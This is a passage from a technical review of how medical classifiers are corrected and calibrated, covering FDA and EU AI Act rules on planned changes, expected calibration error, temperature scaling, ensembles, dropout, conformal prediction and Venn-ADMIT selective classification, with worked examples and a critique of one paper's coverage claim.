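The last column mostly concerns building a medical model or adapting it to a new setting. Success at these tasks does not show that a method can correct a model already in use without causing new errors elsewhere. If a few labels are wrong, editing the support set is the sensible first attempt, because the hospital can see what changed and reverse it. If probabilities are consistently too high or too low, recalibration is simpler. If the network cannot distinguish one disease from another, it needs further training.

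### How regulators treat changes

A model that changes after approval poses a problem for regulators, because they approved it based on tests of an earlier version. American and European rules both allow a manufacturer to describe certain changes in advance. These rules matter most for software that helps diagnose or treat patients, since a tool that only assigns billing codes is generally not a medical device in the United States.

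The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that it contain three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. Manufacturers can use these plans in all three main routes to market, from clearance based on similarity to an existing device to the stricter approval required for high-risk devices.

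The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

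The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule in Article 43(4). After any "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

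A support set edited by hand may not count as a system that "continues to learn". The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as automatic adaptation, which fits a system that automatically stores each confirmed case better than one in which a doctor corrects labels. The distinction may matter little in practice, because Article 3(23) of the Act already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment from its definition of a substantial modification. The recital also treats a change as substantial only if it may affect compliance or if the intended purpose changes.

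These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Recital 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes amendments to Article 43(3), which covers the bodies that carry out assessments, but not to the rule on planned changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate Commission proposal under which the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. If that proposal became law, Article 43(4) would lose most of its importance for these devices.

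A hospital that edits a purchased system may also take on duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that changes by third parties, as well as by the provider, can trigger new obligations. A manufacturer that gives hospitals an editable support set would therefore do well to state which edits its own assessment covers.

### Which edits a plan could cover

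A manufacturer cannot know in advance which labels will turn out to be wrong, but it can specify how a hospital finds and corrects them. The easiest edit to plan is probably adding confirmed cases from diagnoses, patient groups and equipment that the original tests covered. The plan could require two independent readers for each label, limit additions to, say, 200 cases a quarter, and exclude repeat visits by the same patient. The same procedure could apply to correcting labels and to removing duplicates or patient data the hospital has to delete.

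For each batch, the plan could require the hospital to repeat the calibration and run reserved test cases before and after the edit. A doctor would review every changed prediction, and the hospital would restore the old support set if sensitivity for a serious diagnosis fell below a fixed limit. These steps closely match the methods and impact assessment that the FDA asks for.

Adding a new disease, or the first cases from children to a model tested on adults, is a poor candidate for such a plan because it could change the intended purpose, even though the hospital would use the same software function. Images from a new type of scanner are a borderline case. A plan might cover them if it named the scanner and required a separate test on its images, because adding a few hundred cases would not by itself show that the frozen network represents those images well.

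## Calibrated probabilities and prediction sets

Editing the support set can correct particular answers, but a clinician also needs to know how likely the next answer is to be right. The standard methods estimate this from the network's output, without comparing the patient with stored cases. Some turn the output into a better-calibrated probability, and others replace the single answer with a set of possible labels.

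### Measuring calibration

Researchers check calibration on labelled cases that the network did not train on. They group the predictions by confidence, meaning the probability the network assigns to the predicted class, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots this share against average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident.

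Suppose a network classifies 100 scans and its confidence falls into three bins.

| Confidence | Scans | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| 80–90% | 30 | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 98% | 86% | 12 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

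B<sub>m</sub> is the set of cases in bin m, acc is the share of them that the model predicts correctly, and conf is their average confidence. In the example, the ECE is 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.50 × 12 = 10.5 percentage points.

A model with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill and a model labels every patient healthy with 95% confidence, its ECE is zero, but it misses all 50 ill patients. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out. Narrow bins contain few cases, and with only 20 scans in a bin, the measured accuracy can easily be off by ten percentage points by chance.

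### Why softmax scores tend to be too high

A network's softmax scores are often higher than its actual accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trace much of this overconfidence to training. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Even after almost every training case is classified correctly, training can lower this loss further by making the network more confident. Raising the true class's probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that case from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. This confidence is justified on the training cases but not on new ones, where the network makes more mistakes.

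On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%. During part of the training of another 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues saw its error on test images fall from 29% to 27% while its loss on those images rose. So the network was getting better at choosing the label but worse at estimating its chance of being right. Greater depth, greater width and less weight decay were all associated with worse calibration, although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that they cause it.

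These results are for networks from 2017, and calibration varied a lot even among those. A hospital therefore has to measure the calibration of its own model.

### Uncertainty that more data can and cannot reduce

*A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about the right model. Either can lead a network to give a probability of 50%. If a scan is blurred, or if experts disagree about what it shows, more training scans of the same kind will not settle the answer. But if the patient is a child and the network was trained almost entirely on adults, training it on scans from more children would probably help.

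The first kind is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. For example, more discharge notes would not make up for the missing creatinine values, but adding those values to the input might.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses, but a single softmax score does not separate them. A clinician can order another test when a patient's scan is ambiguous, while a data team can collect more cases of a kind the network has rarely seen.

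### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

$$\hat{p} = \max_c \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With T = 1, scores of 6, 3 and 0 give the top class a probability of 95%. This falls to 79% with T = 2 and 67% with T = 3. To choose T, one runs the calibration set through the frozen network and picks the value with the lowest loss. This T is separate from the temperature in the nearest-neighbour formula.

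Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues also tried learning a full matrix of weights for the scores, which requires about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. This method overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, T, so it needs far fewer cases and can be fitted in a fraction of a second. Dividing the scores by T keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted label and the accuracy do not change.

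Temperature scaling is limited because it applies the same T to every prediction. If a network is overconfident about a rare disease and underconfident about a common one, any T that improves calibration for one makes it worse for the other. The method also assumes that new patients resemble the calibration set. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites a large 2019 comparison in which calibration deteriorated under distribution shift.

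### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble addresses epistemic uncertainty by comparing the answers of several networks trained equally well on the same data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training five networks. Each starts from different random weights and goes through the full training set in a different order. The ensemble's probability for a class is the average of the five networks' probabilities.

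If all five networks give a patient a 50% chance of disease, their agreement suggests that the case is ambiguous and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If they give 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently did not determine the answer, which suggests epistemic uncertainty.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training each network on a different random sample of the cases, to make the networks differ, made the results worse. Such a sample, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and deep networks usually perform better with more data.

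In experiments, ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout, and their predictions were more uncertain for inputs from a different dataset. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and five times the computation for each prediction. A hospital that bought one finished network cannot build a full ensemble from it. It could train five small memory layers on top of the frozen network, but all five would share the frozen network's errors.

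Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Normally, all units are on when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave dropout on during prediction, run the same case many times, and use the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. They justify this by showing a link to Bayesian inference, which uses a distribution of plausible models instead of the single model that ordinary training produces. According to *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the method's main advantage is that training does not have to change. A network already trained with dropout can use the method immediately.

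The spread of dropout's predictions may not show where a network is unreliable. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted small networks to points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle of the training data. Two Bayesian methods became more uncertain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread from dropout stayed about the same everywhere, including where its predictions were poor. The result held for different random starts and for 15, 50 and 150 training points.

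These experiments used toy problems and networks with two small hidden layers, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method fully would take more experiments. Still, the gap represents patients unlike anyone in the training data, for whom a warning matters most. Combining dropout networks from several random starts made the uncertainty grow in the gap, but that amounts to training an ensemble.

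### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true label at a guaranteed average rate. The split version uses a calibration set separate from the training set and keeps the network fixed.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, for example, the calibration scores are the 99 probabilities that the network gave to the cases' true labels. A new patient's prediction set contains every label for which at least 10 calibration scores are no higher than the network's probability for that label. This threshold comes from adding one to the count to include the new patient, dividing by 100, and requiring a result above 0.10.

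| Possible label | Network's probability | Calibration scores no higher | Result | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 41 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.30 | 12 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Normal | 0.08 | 3 | 0.04 | No |

The prediction set for this patient contains pneumonia and heart failure. In the fourth column, the value of 0.04 for "normal" means that very few calibration patients had a score for their true label as low as this patient's score for "normal". The numbers in this column are not probabilities of disease.

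The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score of the new patient's true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, assuming no ties. The true label is left out only if its score is among the lowest ten, which happens 10% of the time. For n calibration cases and an error rate α, the theorem is

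$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where X is the patient's data, Y the true label and C the prediction set. The upper limit requires that there are no ties.

The theorem assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines cases as exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Several notes from one patient can violate this assumption, and so can a calibration set collected before the hospital changed its scanner. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee does not depend on whether the model is correct, so it holds even if the network predicts poorly.

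A bad network can still give valid coverage, but its prediction sets will be large. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even random scores would give valid coverage, but the sets would then be random selections of labels, large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time. Coverage alone is therefore a poor way to compare methods, which should also be judged on how large their sets are and whether harder cases get larger sets.

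The size of the calibration set limits how low an error rate a hospital can usefully choose. With 99 cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, so at any error rate below 1% every label enters every set. The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital has only one. For a 90% target, its actual long-run coverage with 99 cases could plausibly be between about 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to roughly 88% to 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that number of cases sufficient for most purposes.

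Angelopoulos and Bates note that the scoring rule above produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of patients too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by scoring each label as its own probability plus those of all likelier labels. If calibration sets the limit at 0.90, the method adds labels from the most likely downwards until their probabilities total at least 0.90. For the patient in the table, it would add pneumonia (0.62), then heart failure (0.92 in total), and stop.

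### What average coverage hides

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a method returns a set containing only "healthy" for all of them. The set contains the true label for 950 patients, so coverage is 95%, even though the method misses every ill patient. The theorem allows this because its coverage guarantee applies to all patients taken together.

Class-conditional conformal prediction calibrates each label separately. To decide whether "ill" enters the set, it compares the new patient's score for "ill" only with the scores of calibration patients who were ill. It does the same for "healthy". Each class then has its own guarantee, so at a 5% error rate the set would leave out "ill" for two or three of the 50 ill patients on average. For known groups such as children, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend running the whole procedure separately for each group. *The limits of distribution-free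 conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual patient without assumptions about the data.

Calibrating each class separately requires enough cases of each. At a 5% error rate, a disease with fewer than 19 calibration patients is included in every prediction set, whatever score the network gives it. For a diagnosis with only three recorded patients, the guarantee still holds, but seeing the diagnosis in a set gives the clinician no information because it appears in all of them.

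The other drawback is that more healthy patients receive both labels. The table shows one way a class-conditional method with 95% coverage could divide the 1,000 patients.

| Set | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Share of these sets with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ill" only | 20 | 47 | 30% |
| "Healthy" only | 2 | 665 | 99.7% |
| Both labels | 28 | 238 | 100% |

The sets contain the true label for 48 of the 50 ill patients and 903 of the 950 healthy ones, so the method meets its 95% guarantee in both classes. But only 20 of the 67 patients whose set contains only "ill" are ill. A doctor who assumed that single-label sets are right 95% of the time would be wrong about most of these patients. The guarantee is about how many patients with a given true label have sets that contain it, whereas the doctor needs to know how often a given set is right. Sets with both labels are always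 right in this example, so they raise the average coverage without helping the doctor decide.

This also happens with real data. Schmaltz and Rasooly built prediction sets at the 90% level for their protein task. On the smaller test set, CASP12, among amino acids that were neither helix nor strand, single-label sets were right 74% to 78% of the time with adaptive prediction sets and a variant of them. Their own class-conditional sets, which also group cases by similarity to the training data, did worse, at 67%. On the grammar task with added news text, among words that were errors, single-label class-conditional sets were right 77% of the time. That is well above the 34% for the adaptive methods but still well short of 90%. Schmaltz and Rasooly therefore use Venn prediction, which estimates how often similar predictions were right, to decide which single labels to accept.

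### Prediction sets for prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested the approach on patient data in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They used 6,951 biopsies to train the network and 837 to calibrate the sets, all from 1,192 men in a Stockholm screening trial. The main test set had 794 biopsies from another 123 men, processed in the same laboratory and with the same scanners.

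Without conformal prediction, the network made 14 errors in deciding whether a biopsy contained cancer, 10 of which were missed cancers. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the prediction sets omitted the true label once, for a cancer labelled benign. The set contained only the correct label for 618 biopsies (78%) and both labels for 175 (22%), which were sent to a pathologist.

The drop from 14 errors to one overstates the improvement, because a set with both labels cannot be wrong. The flagging still seems useful, since the flagged biopsies appear to have included nearly all the network's mistakes. If the single labels matched the network's own answers, 13 of the 14 errors were among the 175 flagged biopsies, so a pathologist would have found about one error in every 13 cases reviewed. Flagging the 175 biopsies with the lowest network confidence might have worked as well.

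The figure of 99.9% also deserves caution. Under the counting rule described above, 837 calibration cases could not exclude any label at that level, because the lowest possible result is 1/838, or 0.12%, which is above the required 0.1%. Olsson and colleagues presumably set their threshold somewhat differently. The 794 biopsies are also too few to confirm an error rate of 0.1%. One error in 794 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, and possibly more, since each man contributed six biopsies on average.

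Grading the cancers from 1 to 5 was much harder. The table gives the results for the 354 biopsies with cancer, compared with one experienced pathologist's grades.

| Output | Correct single grade | Several grades, including the true one | True grade missed | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 237 (67%) | – | 117 (33%) | – |
| Sets at the 67% level | 174 (49%) | 72 (20%) | 98 (28%) | 10 (3%) |
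| Sets at the 80% level | 132 (37%) | 153 (43%) | 62 (18%) | 7 (2%) |

An empty set also misses the true grade, so the total miss rates were 31% and 19%, just below the permitted 33% and 20%. The sets spread errors more evenly across grades than the network alone, which misgraded 15% of grade 1 cancers but 61% of grade 3 cancers, which were far rarer in the training data. At the 67% level, leaving out empty sets, the sets missed 23% to 32% of each grade. But only 23% of grade 3 biopsies received a correct single grade, compared with 39% from the network alone.

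Some of this uncertainty would remain with any amount of training data, because pathologists disagree about grades. On 87 further biopsies, each graded by 23 specialists, the prediction sets at the 67% level contained 65% of the specialists' grades, and those at the 80% level contained 83%. The width of the sets thus roughly matched the disagreement among specialists.

Olsson and colleagues also tested 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including benign tissue that resembles cancer. The network alone made 44 errors (25%). The prediction sets missed the true label in three cases but flagged 143 (80%) for review. Flagging is probably the right response to unfamiliar tissue, although it leaves most of the cases to the pathologist. The guarantee did not hold on slides from other scanners and laboratories, which were not exchangeable with the calibration set.

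### Other medical uses

Most studies of uncertainty in classifying medical images have used Monte Carlo dropout, according to Zou and colleagues. They describe a 2017 study of diabetic eye disease by Leibig and colleagues, in which referring uncertain images to a specialist improved diagnostic performance on the rest. In 2022, Dolezal and colleagues used dropout to measure the uncertainty of a network that distinguished two types of lung cancer on tissue slides. They set the cut-off for high confidence using only training data, and predictions above it were more accurate than the others on two large external datasets. Both studies suggest that the spread from dropout can rank medical cases usefully, even if it fails to grow in the gaps of a toy problem. Good ranking is enough for choosing which images a specialist should see, but it does not ensure that the uncertainty estimates are calibrated.

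In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) survey research published since 2020 and find that methods that act during training have developed the most. One example is evidential deep learning, in which a single pass through one network gives both a prediction and an estimate of how much evidence supports it. Researchers have applied it to eye images and to grading prostate cancer. Lechuga López and colleagues consider deep ensembles more effective than Bayesian networks for structured health records, but recommend Bayesian networks for estimating uncertainty about individual pixels in images. They also find that few healthcare applications use any of these methods.

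### Confidence from language models

When a language model answers a medical question in free text, there is no short list of classes to apply the softmax to. One can instead ask the model to state its confidence, for instance "80%". This works even with a closed commercial model, but the model generates the number as text, with no mechanism that ties it to how often such answers are right. Prompting the model again to review its reasoning before it states a confidence, as in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, produces another number with the same limitation. A hospital can test either number with the binned comparison described above, using questions with known answers.

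Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If a model names pulmonary embolism in seven of ten attempts, pneumonia in two and a heart attack in one, the agreement is 70%. A person or another program first has to group answers that use different words for the same diagnosis. The result also depends on how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words. With none, all ten answers would normally be the same, so the agreement would be 100% for every question, whether or not the answer was right.

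Repeated answers from one model all come from the same weights, unlike those from an ensemble. If the model has learned an outdated drug dose, it may give that dose ten times out of ten. High agreement therefore shows only that the model is consistent, though low agreement is still a good reason to check an answer.

Conformal prediction can use either measure as its score. With repeated answers, however, a diagnosis that never appears in the ten attempts scores zero. If the true diagnosis never appeared for at least 10 of 99 calibration questions, then at a 10% error rate the set must admit scores of zero, and so include every possible diagnosis. The hospital could accept a higher error rate or ask each question more often, but asking more often will not help if the model never produces the right diagnosis for some patients.

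## Estimating reliability from matching training cases

Temperature scaling and standard conformal prediction treat two patients alike if the network gives them the same scores, even if one closely resembles dozens of correctly classified training cases and the other resembles none. Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022), in *Approximate Conditional Coverage via Neural Model Approximations*, use this difference to decide which predictions to accept. The predictions come from their nearest-neighbour formula, which replaces the network's own output.

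### Agreement and distance

The agreement count, q, is the number of training cases in a row, starting from the one nearest the new case, that the network classified correctly and that belong to the class predicted for the new case. Its maximum is 25, the number of neighbours in the formula.

| Neighbour | Network's prediction | True label | Agreement count so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 1 |
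| 2 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 2 |
| 3 | Pneumonia | Normal | 2, and the count stops |
| 4 to 25 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 2 |

The value of q depends heavily on the order of the neighbours. If the mislabelled or misclassified case had been the nearest, q would be 0 despite 24 good matches. Wrong labels in the support set therefore make q too low. If 3% of stored labels were wrong at random, only 47% of new cases with otherwise perfect neighbours would reach q = 25, because 0.97^25 ≈ 0.47.

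The count doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are, so Schmaltz and Rasooly also use the distance to training, the distance from the new case's exemplar vector to the closest one in the support set.

The protein task is to classify each amino acid as part of a helix, a strand or neither. The formula's accuracy on the validation data varied as follows.

| Distance to training | q = 0 | q = 25 | All values of q |
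|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median used as the cut-off | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| At or above it | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| All distances | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The agreement count q separates reliable from unreliable predictions far better than distance does. About 22% of the amino acids had q = 0 and 24% had q = 25, which is full agreement. Much of the accuracy gap between close cases (0.82) and distant ones (0.70) arises because 35% of close cases have full agreement, compared with 16% of distant ones. Among cases with q = 25, distant ones are only two points less accurate overall than close ones.

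Distance affects accuracy more for some classes than for others. At q = 25, accuracy was 0.98 for helices at either distance. For strands it fell from 0.96 to 0.90 at the greater distance, and for amino acids in neither structure it fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Someone who cared mainly about strands couldn't see this difference between classes from the overall accuracy.

The accuracies in the table come from cases outside the training set, so they test whether agreement is informative even though the neighbours are training cases, whose labels a network easily gets right. However, the agreement count overlaps with the formula's score, since 25 correctly classified neighbours of one class all push the score towards that class. The table does not show how much q would add if the score were already known.

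### Two probabilities for one prediction

A group of similar past cases suggests an obvious estimate of reliability, which is the share of them that the model predicted correctly. Venn prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed in 2003, refines this estimate by adding the new case to the group. Nobody yet knows whether the new prediction is right, so the method computes the share twice, once for each possibility. If k of n calibration cases in the group are right, the two results are

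$$p_0 = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad p_1 = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

where p<sub>0</sub> assumes that the new prediction is wrong and p<sub>1</sub> that it is right. With 38 of 40 correct, they are 38/41 = 0.927 and 39/41 = 0.951. Both exceed 0.9, so a model with a 0.9 target would give its answer. With 36 of 40 correct, they are 0.878 and 0.902, and a cautious model would decline because the lower one is below the target.

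The two probabilities always differ by 1/(n + 1), which measures how much one more case could change the estimate. This gap is not a confidence interval. With 40 cases it is only 0.024, but the group's true accuracy could easily differ from the observed share by five percentage points or more.

The method does not specify how to form the groups. Venn–Abers prediction forms them from the model's score alone, by fitting a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Giovannotti (2022), in *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors*, tested it on a range of language tasks and found that it gave well-calibrated probabilities with no loss of accuracy. Schmaltz and Rasooly instead form their groups mainly from neighbours.

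### From calibration cases to an answer

The full method, Venn-ADMIT, is a selective classifier, meaning it may decline to answer. It first builds a conformal prediction set, then uses Venn prediction to check the set if it contains only one label. Schmaltz notes in *Presentations* that the first version of the paper had only the prediction sets, called ADMIT.

Schmaltz and Rasooly divide the validation cases left over from fitting the formula into two calibration halves of equal size. For each new case, the procedure with a 0.9 target is:

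1. In the first half, find the calibration cases with the same q and a similar distance to training. "Similar" means within one standard deviation, measured on the distances of correctly predicted calibration cases with q above zero.
2. Divide these cases by true class and set a conformal threshold for each class, chosen so that about nine in ten cases of that class give their true label a probability above it.
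3. Put the predicted class in the set, along with any other class whose probability exceeds its threshold. Decline to answer if the set has more than one label.
4. In the second half, find the cases with the same q, a similar distance, the same predicted class and a single-label set. Use them to compute the two Venn probabilities.
5. Give the predicted class as the answer if the lower probability is at least 0.9, and decline otherwise.

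The protein thresholds show how distance affects the third step. Suppose an amino acid has q = 25 and the formula gives it 92% for helix, 6% for strand and 2% for neither. For cases close to training, the threshold for strand was 0.95, so the set contains only "helix". For distant cases, the threshold was 0.04, so the set also contains "strand" and the method declines.

The threshold drops sharply because it cuts off the tenth of true strands with the lowest predicted probability for "strand". That probability is still high near the threshold when fewer than a tenth of strands are misclassified, but when slightly more than a tenth are, the threshold falls among the errors, where the probability is close to zero. Single-label sets therefore come mostly from groups in which the formula is right about 90% of the time for the other classes too.

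To protect against distribution shift, Schmaltz and Rasooly can also give the new case extra weight in the Venn step. A second nearest-neighbour formula divides a total weight of one among all the calibration cases, giving closer ones more. If the cases in the new case's group hold only a third of that weight, the new case counts three times. With 38 of the group's 40 cases correct, the lower probability then falls from 0.927 to 38/43 = 0.884, and the method declines the case. Another option is to decline every case with q below 25.

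### Results at a 0.9 target

The table compares the methods on the smaller protein test set, CASP12, and on learners' essays mixed with news text, where the task is to find grammatically incorrect words. For the conformal methods, a prediction is admitted when its set contains exactly one label.

| Method | Proteins: accuracy for helix / strand / neither | Admitted | Grammar: accuracy for correct words / errors | Admitted |
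|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, every case | 0.71 overall | 100% | 0.98 / 0.27 | 100% |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 0.95 / 0.86 / 0.74 | 36% | 0.97 / 0.34 | 83% |
| Localised conformal prediction | 0.97 / 0.82 / 0.84 | 30% | 1.00 / 0.19 | 91% |
| ADMIT sets | 0.94 / 0.87 / 0.67 | 34% | 0.93 / 0.77 | 22% |
| Venn-ADMIT with extra weight | 0.96 / 0.87 / 0.89 | 16% | 1.00 / 0.92 | 5% |

Localised conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases near the new one. On the grammar data, it did worse on errors than the formula did when the formula answered every time. Only about 7% of the words are errors, so a method can meet a 90% target for average coverage while doing badly on them.

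Venn-ADMIT raised accuracy on errors from 0.27 to 0.92, but it answered for only about 4,600 of some 93,000 words. A screening tool that did the same would leave people to check nearly all the text. Fewer than 930 of the answered words were real errors. The test set has more than 6,000 errors, so the method gave no answer for at least five in six of them.

The extra safeguards were necessary on this data. Without them, Venn-ADMIT admitted 12% of the words and its accuracy on errors was 0.75. Declining every case with q below 25 raised that accuracy to 0.89, and the extra weight raised it to 0.92. Schmaltz and Rasooly recommend the q = 25 restriction as the default where mistakes would have serious consequences.

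Accuracy on CASP12 was 0.87 for strands and 0.89 for amino acids in neither structure, both just below the 0.90 target. The admitted strands were only about 1% of the test set, or roughly 70 amino acids, too few to distinguish 0.87 from 0.90. Still, the ADMIT sets alone had the same strand accuracy while admitting about six times as many strands. On the larger protein test set, TS115, Venn-ADMIT met the target for all three classes, with accuracies of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.91, and admitted 24% of the amino acids.

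Accepting every prediction with q = 25 on the protein validation data gives almost the same figures, with an overall accuracy of 0.96 for 24% of cases. Schmaltz and Rasooly report that nearly all admitted predictions had q = 25. On data like the training data, the conformal and Venn steps may therefore add little to this rule.

The conformal methods also admitted many more cases, and a stricter method is usually more accurate on the cases it keeps. Schmaltz and Rasooly do not report a fairer comparison, which would raise the cut-off on the formula's own probability until it admitted the same share of cases (5% or 16%).

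Venn-ADMIT was not better on every task. On film reviews, where the formula was already right 93% of the time, Venn-ADMIT admitted 76% of the reviews with an accuracy of 0.94, while a variant of adaptive prediction sets admitted 93% with an accuracy of 0.96. This may be partly because the conformal methods other than ADMIT could use the whole validation set for calibration. On Twitter messages, where the formula's accuracy was 0.79, Venn-ADMIT admitted 29% with an accuracy of 0.95 and the ADMIT sets admitted 33% with an accuracy of 0.94, so the Venn step changed little there too.

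All the class accuracies above group cases by their true label, but Venn prediction groups them by predicted label, and the resulting accuracies can differ. Suppose a method labels 980 of 1,000 words as correct and is right about 970 of them, and labels the other 20 as errors and is right about 19. Both labels are right at least 95% of the time, yet the method finds only 19 of the 29 real errors, or 66%. Schmaltz and Rasooly's tables are therefore a demanding test that Venn prediction is not guaranteed to pass, and the strand result alone does not contradict its theory.

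### Does the guarantee hold?

Schmaltz and Rasooly also claim that admitted predictions are right at least 90% of the time on average if the calibration cases and new cases within each band are independent draws from the same population. They say this follows directly from a theorem about Venn prediction, but the theorem, though correct, does not support the claim.

Let Y be 1 if the new prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The theorem says that p<sub>Y</sub>, the member of the pair that matches the truth, is perfectly calibrated:

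$$P(Y = 1 \mid p_Y) = p_Y$$

To see why, we can pool the n calibration cases with the new case. If m of the n + 1 predictions are right, and the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, its prediction has an m/(n + 1) chance of being right. This equals p<sub>Y</sub>, because m is k + 1 if the new prediction is right and k if it is wrong.

But the method has to admit or reject a prediction before anyone knows Y, so it uses the lower probability, p<sub>0</sub>, which depends only on the calibration cases. Suppose a group has a true accuracy of 0.85 and 40 calibration cases. The method admits predictions from this group if at least 37 of the 40 are right, which happens by chance about 13% of the time. A new patient's prediction is still right with probability 0.85, so the admitted predictions fall short of 0.9 accuracy.

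This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies to a different selection of cases. When exactly 36 calibration cases are right, its probability, p<sub>Y</sub>, also reaches 0.9 if the new prediction is right, but not if it is wrong. Including these borderline cases only when the new prediction is right raises the accuracy of the selected predictions to 92%. A hospital couldn't select cases this way because it would need to know the correct answer in advance.

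Van der Laan and Alaa's *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* extends the approach beyond yes-or-no outcomes and states the guarantee more cautiously. The method returns a set of predictions that shrinks as the amount of data grows. At least one prediction in the set is calibrated, but a user cannot tell which one.

The failure matters less if many other groups are well above the target. With equal numbers of groups at 0.85 and 0.95, each with 40 calibration cases, the rule would admit 13% of the weaker groups and 86% of the stronger ones. Average accuracy across the admitted groups would be about 0.94. Answers for patients in the admitted weaker groups would still be right only 85% of the time, and if most groups are weak, average accuracy would also fall below the target.

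Larger groups make large shortfalls rare, as the table shows.

| Calibration cases in the group | Correct predictions needed | Chance of admission if true accuracy is 0.85 | Chance if it is 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37 | 13% | 35% |
| 100 | 91 | 5.5% | 33% |
| 400 | 361 | 0.1% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 901 | Below 0.01% | 14% |

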